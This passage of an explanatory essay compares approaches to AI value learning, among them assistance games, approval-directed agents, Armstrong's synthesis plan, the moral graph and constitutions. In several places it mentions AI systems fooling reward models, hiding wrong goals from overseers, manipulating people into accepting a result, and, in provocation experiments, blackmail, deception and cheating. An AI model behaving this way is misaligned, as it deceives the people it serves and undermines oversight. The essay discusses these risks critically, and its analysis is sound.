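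The assistant depended on a good simulation of people. Programs that planned how to complete the blueprint efficiently built much faster than real players and predicted their actions badly. Programs that imitated recordings of five players predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best simulation combined imitation with planning. Laidlaw and colleagues could tell which simulation was best because they had given the players their blueprints and so knew what each player wanted. They could not check a simulation of Anna this way, because nobody has a blueprint of what she wants from her life.

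They suggest training chatbots in the same way, with a second language model checking whether the chatbot completed a task that was hidden from it at the start. The chatbot would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user, but it could still gain by fooling the second model, which would have the same weaknesses as any other reward model.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant together earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. Cutting the per-round shortfall to a tenth of its size takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the two share a code beforehand.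 No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

Two assumptions behind the guarantee matter for value learning. The first is that the assistant sees how much reward the person received after each round, which is hard to measure by either route to human values. The second is that the person's preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover preferences that the assistant can influence, such as Bob's new taste for conspiracy theories.

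### Goal inference with unlimited data

These designs would be less necessary if enough data could reveal what people want. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that it would not, using the easiest version of the problem. In this version, a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what Anna would do after anything she might observe, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

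He starts with a system that has a perfect model of a city planner's behaviour. It could design a city as well as she does, but it would also make all her mistakes. To do better, it needs to know which of her decisions were mistakes. Checking whether the model predicts accurately, the usual test, won't reveal them, because a good model predicts the mistakes too.

Designers would therefore have to supply a theory of how people make mistakes. Treating mistakes as random noise is a poor theory, because human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled search for what the brain is optimising might well return "reproductive success", which is not what people mean by their values. Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of rationality would be easier than describing human behaviour completely.

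Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any acceptable explanation of a person's behaviour would be long. Christiano still thinks inferring goals from users is a particularly promising approach, and wants researchers to develop it alongside other AI capabilities.

### Narrow value learning

The easy goal inference problem belongs to ambitious value learning, which *Value Learning* describes as an attempt to give an AI system the correct utility function. Narrow value learning aims only to find out what someone wants in a particular task.

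Inferring people's values from their behaviour can work with existing crude theories of human error. Someone driving to work mostly wants a short, safe and comfortable trip, and treating her wrong turns as noise does little harm. Christiano thinks this kind of inference is good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. The consequences of those decisions spread well beyond any one task.

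A narrow system can also cause trouble outside its task. A route planner that has learned exactly what drivers want may send thousands of them past a school, because it never learned to consider the children's safety. A similar problem can arise when a company combines many narrow systems. One might schedule deliveries, another set prices and a third hire staff. Together they would be running the company, though none of them had learned the company's purpose. Christiano leaves open the possibility that narrow learning could become part of a more general solution, but he expects that to require new ideas.

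### Approval-directed systems

The same researcher has proposed a different way to avoid learning a complete utility function. An approval-directed system predicts how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The system doesn't need to learn the overseer's reasons for approving.

If Anna oversees a chess program of this kind, it will choose moves that she would judge to be good. Unless she gets help, its decisions are limited by her ability to judge them, so it will miss a brilliant sacrifice that she would consider a blunder even after long thought. But mistakes in the set-up should often be less dangerous. If she rates actions carelessly, the program will play badly, whereas a program that had learned a wrong goal might work hard to stop her from noticing.

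Anna would still have to say how much better one action is than another. Suppose her car is deciding whether to cross a bridge. It estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and assumes that Anna knows whether it is safe. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the car crosses. These ordinal ratings don't show how bad a collapse would be. If she instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.995, so the car takes the detour.

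Asking Anna to rate every action would take up all her time. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a way to ask her only rarely:

1. One learning program proposes an action. In 99% of cases, the system simply takes it.
2. In the other 1%, a second program can accept the proposal or challenge it.
3. If the second program challenges, Anna scores the outputs of both.
4. To help her judge, she can consult further approval-directed systems, in which the second program checks every action.

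The first program chooses as if Anna were going to score every action, so even rare checks can influence everything it does. But a wide search might still find an action whose description misleads her into approving it. Rating single steps instead of whole plans gives the system less room to build up a deceptive plan, but makes it easier for a series of harmless-looking steps to lead somewhere she would have rejected. Her helpers would have to be good enough to notice where the steps were leading.

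### Which of the five difficulties remain

| Difficulty | Assistance game | Narrow value learning | Approval-directed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating values from mistakes | Keeps it: the machine needs a model of how the person errs | Postpones it: crude models of error work in simple tasks | Postpones it: the system follows the overseer's judgement, mistakes included |
| Deciding whose and which values count | Keeps it: the basic game has one person with one reward function | Keeps it: someone has to choose the task and whom it serves | Keeps it: someone has to choose the overseer |
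| Comparing people | Keeps it for any group | Removes it only if the task affects one person | Keeps it: the overseer has to weigh people's interests herself |
| Extending values to new situations | Postpones it: the machine can ask while it is still unsure | Postpones it: the system stays within its task | Postpones it: the overseer judges each case as it comes up |
| Keeping a measure valid once it is optimised | Removes the reward for false approval, but keeps errors in the machine's model | Postpones it: a small task offers fewer errors to exploit | Keeps it: the system looks for the highest predicted rating |

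The assistance game barely addresses the two difficulties about groups. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version for several people with competing aims, but leave it to future work. If Anna's brother wants the letters that she is happy to throw out, the assistant's uncertainty about what each of them wants gives it no way to decide whose wishes should prevail.

Postponing a difficulty helps only if people can still correct the system when the difficulty arises. A system that misjudges how Anna likes her tea can do better tomorrow, but if it burns her letters, it can't recover them. The designs are therefore most convincing for assistants that do reversible tasks and check with someone who understands their actions well enough to judge them.

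## Can preferences be corrected or replaced as the target?

Anna's assistant can ask her about every box in the attic, but her answers won't help much if they contradict each other or if she has never thought about the question. Some researchers would therefore correct people's preferences before a system acts on them. Others would give the system a different target, such as norms for its role, values that people judge to be wise, or a written set of principles.

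### Armstrong's synthesis programme

Stuart Armstrong helped prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person values, but in 2019 he published a plan for building a person's utility function. He gave this approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about the plan, describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions it needs.

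Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. When Anna thinks "I won't go down that alley, because I might get mugged", she is comparing two situations that differ in one respect and ignoring everything else about them. Armstrong defines her values in terms of thoughts like this. This normative assumption avoids the theorem by using how Anna decides as well as what she does.

The plan has roughly five steps:

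1. Ask Anna short hypothetical questions and record her partial preferences, along with how much each one matters to her.
2. Group similar ones and extend them to situations she has not considered. Her fear of the alley might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up, with each counting according to its weight.
4. Change the weights to reflect her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.
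5. Change the method itself if she has views about it. A philosopher might want simple principles to count for more.

The questions have to be short because a long scenario could create the preference the interviewer was looking for. Armstrong would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because ordinary concepts may not apply there.

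Suppose the gym member's wish for fitness has a weight of 4 and his wish for quiet evenings has a weight of 5. Going to the gym tonight would satisfy only the wish for fitness, so the weights favor the sofa. But he also wishes he cared more about his health. If that raises the weight of fitness by half, to 6, the weights favor the gym. If it raises the weight by a fifth, to 4.8, they still favor the sofa. Armstrong hopes that choices like the size of this increase won't matter much, because any reasonable version should avoid disasters. He may be right about disasters, but an assistant that plans the man's evenings needs to know how large the increase should be.

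The procedure corrects factual mistakes. If a woman wants to date someone because she wrongly believes he would make her happy and respected, the system keeps her wish for happiness and respect and steers her away from him. The procedure does not correct bad values, so a bigot's utility function will still include the bigotry.

A system would need something like a far more advanced fMRI to read partial preferences directly. Until that exists, it would have to estimate them from what people do, what psychologists know about how people think, and what people say when they have little reason to lie. The programme therefore still depends on both routes to human values, but it gives designers a reason to trust a piece of evidence in some cases and not in others.

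Armstrong, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, says that contradictory, changeable and manipulable values are relatively easy to deal with, but that values people don't yet have are hard. His example is an elected leader who starts to behave like an authoritarian, which is partly "tyranny, which we should resist" and partly "a bad government, which we should vote out". People who have never faced such a case may have no preference for a system to find. Armstrong concludes that we should avoid futures so strange that our moral categories break down.

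A reader of the plan raised a harder case. He valued positive conscious experiences but could not say which physical systems have them, and he doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do so. His later *Full toy model for preference learning* tests the procedure on a much easier case, a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

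### How could anyone check the result?

Armstrong says that his procedure constructs a person's utility function rather than discovering it. Some philosophers believe that a correct one exists, but none of their theories provides a way to find it, and he thinks it would be very dangerous to build a system on the assumption that it can be found. Another reader pointed out that, as a result, once designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, the system has no "actual preferences" to check its answer against.

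Armstrong's main reassurance is that even a rough version would rule out the worst outcomes. Anyone can see that people would reject a system that ended all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain, so a very intelligent system could see it too. A reader objected that this argument fails if designers compute the utility function separately and then give it to the system, because the system's intelligence would come too late to correct the function. Armstrong answered that the system would do the approximating itself, using a definition of the ideal result and a list of valid ways to approximate it. The reader then asked how anyone could be confident that the ideal result captures what people care about. Armstrong pointed to the parts of his plan that guard against disaster and said the question needed more research.

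Designers could test the procedure on artificial agents, or let people inspect the finished utility function and veto it. But a veto isn't much use if people would reject any answer, and Armstrong expects that they almost inevitably will, simply because someone else is telling them what they really prefer. He suggests involving them in constructing the function. He also raises the possibility of the system subtly manipulating people into accepting the result, if it seemed safe. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the system less. Manipulation would also make the veto worthless as a check, since people's agreement would show only that the manipulation had worked.

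The programme therefore still requires separating values from mistakes, when mental models are read and weights are chosen. It also requires handling new situations in step 2, and nobody yet knows how to do that well. It covers one person at a time, so it leaves comparisons between people for later.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more thorough correction, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He argued that a system should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. It should extrapolate our wishes in the way we would want and act where the answers converge.

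Extrapolation is attractive because many disagreements rest on false beliefs. If two neighbours argue about a phone mast only because one of them thinks it causes cancer, giving them both the facts may end the argument. A system that learned only their present preferences would have to favour one of them. Extrapolation also avoids tying the future to today's prejudices, which Armstrong's procedure would preserve in anyone who had no wish to lose them.

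Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that it is unclear how a system would do this. It would have to simulate what people might want, and nobody could easily inspect the result.

There is also more than one way to know more and think longer. Suppose one copy of Anna spent ten years studying moral philosophy and another spent ten years nursing the dying. Both would be better informed than she is now, but they might disagree about when doctors should stop treating a patient. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating Anna in the way she would want, but she may have no view about which copy's judgment should count.

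Armstrong has a related objection to reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by refining her preferences until they fit together. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, he points out that very simple preferences reach this state most easily. Someone who cares about nothing has no conflicts to resolve. If many people ended up with the same idealised values, the process might have thrown away most of what they cared about. This is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof that an extrapolation has gone well, but it does not show that every extrapolation goes wrong.

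Yudkowsky's proposal needs no common unit for comparing people where their extrapolated wishes agree, but it offers little guidance where they disagree. The question of whose values count becomes a question of how to extrapolate them. Someone has to decide which experiences improve a person's judgement and when to stop extrapolating, and different choices may lead to different values.

### The case against preferences

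*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even well-corrected preferences are the wrong target. It uses the term "preferentist" for the view that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means maximising preference satisfaction, and that AI systems should therefore match those preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference does not include the reasons for it. Suppose two diners never order beef, one because of her cholesterol and the other because he objects to killing cattle. If a restaurant starts to serve beef grown from cells, only the second diner is likely to try it. A system could predict this from the diners' reasons but not from their past orders, which are identical. The researchers therefore want systems to learn the concepts people use to judge things, such as health, honesty or beauty. In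 their model of a decision, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other if she can, and then chooses.

Sometimes a person can't rank two options. In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either, and they may not be equally good to her. If they were, an extra $100 for moving would make her prefer to move, and it probably wouldn't. Such a gap in her preferences breaks the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so no utility function can represent them exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which real people had gaps like this.

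They accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as grocery shopping or trip planning, because people are usually willing to trade price against quality or time against comfort. They think it fails for an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years.

#### What a preferentist can reply

A utility function can include people's reasons for their preferences. A system could score meals separately for saturated fat and for animals killed, then learn how much weight each diner gives the two scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that many standards are too complex to treat as simple features. Judging whether a research paper is novel, for example, requires comparing it with everything already known in the field. But a utility function could use the result of that comparison as an input, so the objection applies mainly to crude utility functions.

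A preferentist can also aim at informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the facts and had thought about them. People's preferences can include concern for others and respect for social norms, so the approach need not be selfish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider both ideas partial solutions. Someone who practises an art form until she loves it has changed what she values, and her new preferences aren't simply better-informed versions of the old ones. A system that models how other people influence her preferences also can't determine from that model which influences are oppressive.

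The gaps are harder for a preferentist to explain away, but he can point out that people have to choose anyway. The woman will either move or stay. An assistant can leave that decision to her and help her understand what each country would be like, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. A system that divides a health budget between cancer drugs and mental health care cannot hand the decision back to every patient. Any split trades one value against the other, and designers may prefer a trade-off they can see. Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum is strongest in this kind of case, although it relies on the conditions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject.

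Armstrong has another reason for wanting a utility function. He thinks agents without one lose value needlessly and tend to drift towards having one, so choosing a stable one at the start is safer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rational agents need one, and warn that complete preferences can be dangerous. For example, if an assistant earned reward for every request it fulfilled, it would gain by persuading Anna to make easier requests. They suggest giving it clear preferences within each task but none about which tasks it gets. They admit nobody knows how to build this into large systems.

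They also propose a way to separate values from mistakes. A system would assume that people make good use of limited time and attention, and would give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. The assumption explains why a tired shopper grabs her usual brand without comparing prices. It explains the gym member less well, since he has had a year to think. The assumption is plausible, but it is still normative.

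### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an AI system to follow norms that suit its role and are agreed on by everyone it affects. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this. A rater who marks one answer as more helpful is usually judging how well each answer meets a standard the developer described to her, rather than which answer she would want for herself. On this view, the trained system approximates that standard, and the developer is wrong to say it has learned anyone's preferences.

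For a general assistant, they suggest four norms:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, or that her wishes in one setting carry over to another.
- It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her decide without claiming to know the best option.
- It respects the values behind her requests and lets them develop without manipulating her.
- It takes other people's values into account, and may refuse to help her harm them.

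*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system that only has to satisfy people's expressed preferences could succeed by shaping those preferences. A role norm can forbid this, as professional rules forbid financial advisers from frightening clients into buying insurance. Someone still has to decide which influences count as manipulation, and the problem of Bob and his piano lessons shows how hard that is.

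The norms can also conflict. Suppose a user who has been trying to stop drinking asks her assistant to order two bottles of wine. Respecting her deeper values might mean refusing, while respecting her right to run her own life might mean placing the order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't offer a definitive list of norms and think society should choose them collectively. They expect different systems to follow different norms, which are easier to agree on than one set of values for everything.

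Whose values count then depends on who takes part in the negotiation. Bargaining also replaces comparisons between people, so no common unit of utility is needed, but it favours whoever can most easily walk away. If developers train a system on people's judgements of whether it followed the norms, it can still learn to look compliant without following them.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to find out which norms people would choose. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing because she cares about it for its own sake. If she is picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, she may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second is something she values in this sense.

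They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and gave them a choice of three questions that a chatbot might receive. A Christian girl was considering an abortion, a parent had a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework, and someone wanted to know what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. The process went as follows:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what an AI system should consider when it answered. If she gave a slogan, it asked about choices she had made herself or people she admired.
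2. It summarised her value on a card, which listed what someone who held the value would pay attention to. She could edit the card until she was satisfied.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
4. If most of them said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result is a moral graph.
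5. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method designed for web pages.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old value, perhaps because the new one clarifies what the old one was really about or balances it against something else. Each judgement applies to a context, such as advising someone in distress.

PageRank lets judgements build on each other. If some people think that A is wiser than B, and others think that D is wiser than A, then D also gets credit for the votes that put A above B. A simple count of votes for D would leave them out.

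The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card, including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and the same percentage thought their value had ended up in a fair position. On questions about trust and representation, the process scored higher than the online voting Anthropic had used to collect rules from the public.

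The ranking also seemed to give weight to relevant experience. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common value among these women was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is only one example, and it relies on treating these women as the experts, when an opponent of abortion might choose different ones.

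The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. It would be useful to test whether participants also approve an equally well-written story supporting the opposite change. The near-absence of cycles is less impressive than it sounds, because each value was connected to only two or three others on average. The fairness question was also gentle, because participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, so nobody saw their value at the bottom.

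Participants were as likely to pick values that came from other questions (38.3%) as values from their own question (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values extend to new situations. It could also mean that the values were general enough to sound wise in any situation, although they are more specific than words like "freedom".

Of the designs in this group, the moral graph has the best evidence that ordinary people can produce the target and accept it. But Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph in their 2024 study, so their results don't show whether a chatbot would follow the values. Participants compare values, not amounts of benefit, so the method doesn't require measuring how strongly people feel or finding a common unit. As a result, someone with a great deal at stake has no more influence than anyone else unless others come to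 see her value as wiser. Where two groups simply want opposite things, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest voting or giving each group its own model.

### Do language models already know what people value?

In 2019 Armstrong argued that designers would have to deliberately build into AI systems a human "theory of mind" (our instinctive grasp of what other people think and want), because nobody can describe it explicitly. A reader replied that nobody can describe explicitly how to recognise a cat either, yet general learning methods recognise cats better than hand-written rules do. Armstrong accepted that such methods might work with the right data, but said they would not settle cases in which people have no clear preference.

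Language models have since made the reader's view look much stronger. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* contrasts them with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from millions of games against itself and had no contact with human values. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing, including advice columns, apologies, court judgements and novels. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says such a model "understands human values fairly innately now". He quit his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. Early in 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

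People write about which of their choices they regret and why, information that a record of behaviour lacks. A model trained on thousands of accounts of unused gym memberships can probably predict which explanation the man's friends would give. This doesn't refute the Armstrong–Mindermann theorem, because the model gets its normative assumptions from the people who wrote the text, and those people disagree with one another.

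If a model understands words such as "helpful" and "harmless", developers can describe the behaviour they want in a document, often called a constitution. In constitutional AI, one version of this approach, a language model reads the principles and judges which of two answers fits them better. Developers then train on these judgements instead of human ones. A few pages of principles can therefore replace much of a large set of human ratings.

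Klingefjord and colleagues see two problems with leaving the details to the model's own understanding. Nobody can inspect the values it uses, and those values may be average ones or reflect biases in its training data. Pew's digital twins suggest that the second worry is reasonable, since they left out every American who wants a complete ban on abortion.

Short principles also leave a lot to interpretation. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a parent whose son refuses to take his prescribed Ritalin. One principle favours the answer that sounds least like medical expertise, and another the answer that best supports life, liberty and personal security. The principles don't settle which should come first. Rules written by members of the public have included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". A longer document that included the reasons for its principles would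 leave less to interpretation, but it couldn't cover every case.

Smart and colleagues worry about models replacing people as judges. A human rater who thinks a principle is wrong can object to it or apply it differently. If one model writes the answers and another scores them, people have fewer chances to contest the values involved.

### Knowing values and acting on them

A model could correctly predict that people would disapprove of an action and do it anyway, because training rewarded the action or because it helps with some other goal. A con artist similarly has to understand what his victims care about in order to deceive them. The chatbot that learned to encourage vulnerable users had to recognise which of them would welcome encouragement. Researchers can test what a model has learned about human values by asking it to judge cases, but to find out how it will act, they have to watch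 it where bad behaviour would be advantageous and where it has no sign that anyone is checking.

Transformer reports that experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour in models have produced blackmail, deception and cheating. These experiments show that learning from human text isn't enough to prevent such behaviour, though they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Human text contains many examples of blackmail and deception, so a model that absorbs human motives will absorb bad ones too.

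Optimists reply that developers can correct these faults as they find them, since each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes this argument, but he also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, expect the hardest problems to come when people can no longer judge what a system is doing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI goes very badly wrong at 25%.

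Learning from text therefore helps most with separating values from mistakes, and it also helps with new situations that resemble familiar ones. The difficulty of optimising a measure remains, but it now applies to the model that judges whether an answer fits the constitution. If that model has blind spots, training will exploit them, as it does with the errors of any other reward model.

### Who writes the constitution?

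The company that trains a model now usually writes the model's constitution. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, objects that no formal democratic body oversees these documents, although they shape how very powerful systems behave. He says they are very effective, and points out that Anthropic's recent models are arguably its best aligned so far. That is weak evidence that constitutions are effective, because much else about the models has changed too.

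Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. Its 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models trained on each one behave. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but then they could not sell their models to the federal government.

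This would give the public more say than it has now, and a three-month briefing allows for more thought than a survey does. But the members would select documents without drafting them, so whoever writes the candidates would still have a lot of influence. The experts from government and industry who prepare the briefing would too. Because the council would approve three constitutions, each company could pick the one that suited it best.

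A hundred people can also miss small groups. If members really were chosen at random, a group making up 1% of the population would have a 37% chance of having no one on the council. The council would also represent only Americans, although people all over the world use the same models. Frazier presents the proposal as a sketch and accepts that it may have fatal flaws in the details. The proposal would move the choice of whose values count from a company to a sample of one country's citizens, who would then have to settle the conflicts between people that the other designs leave open.
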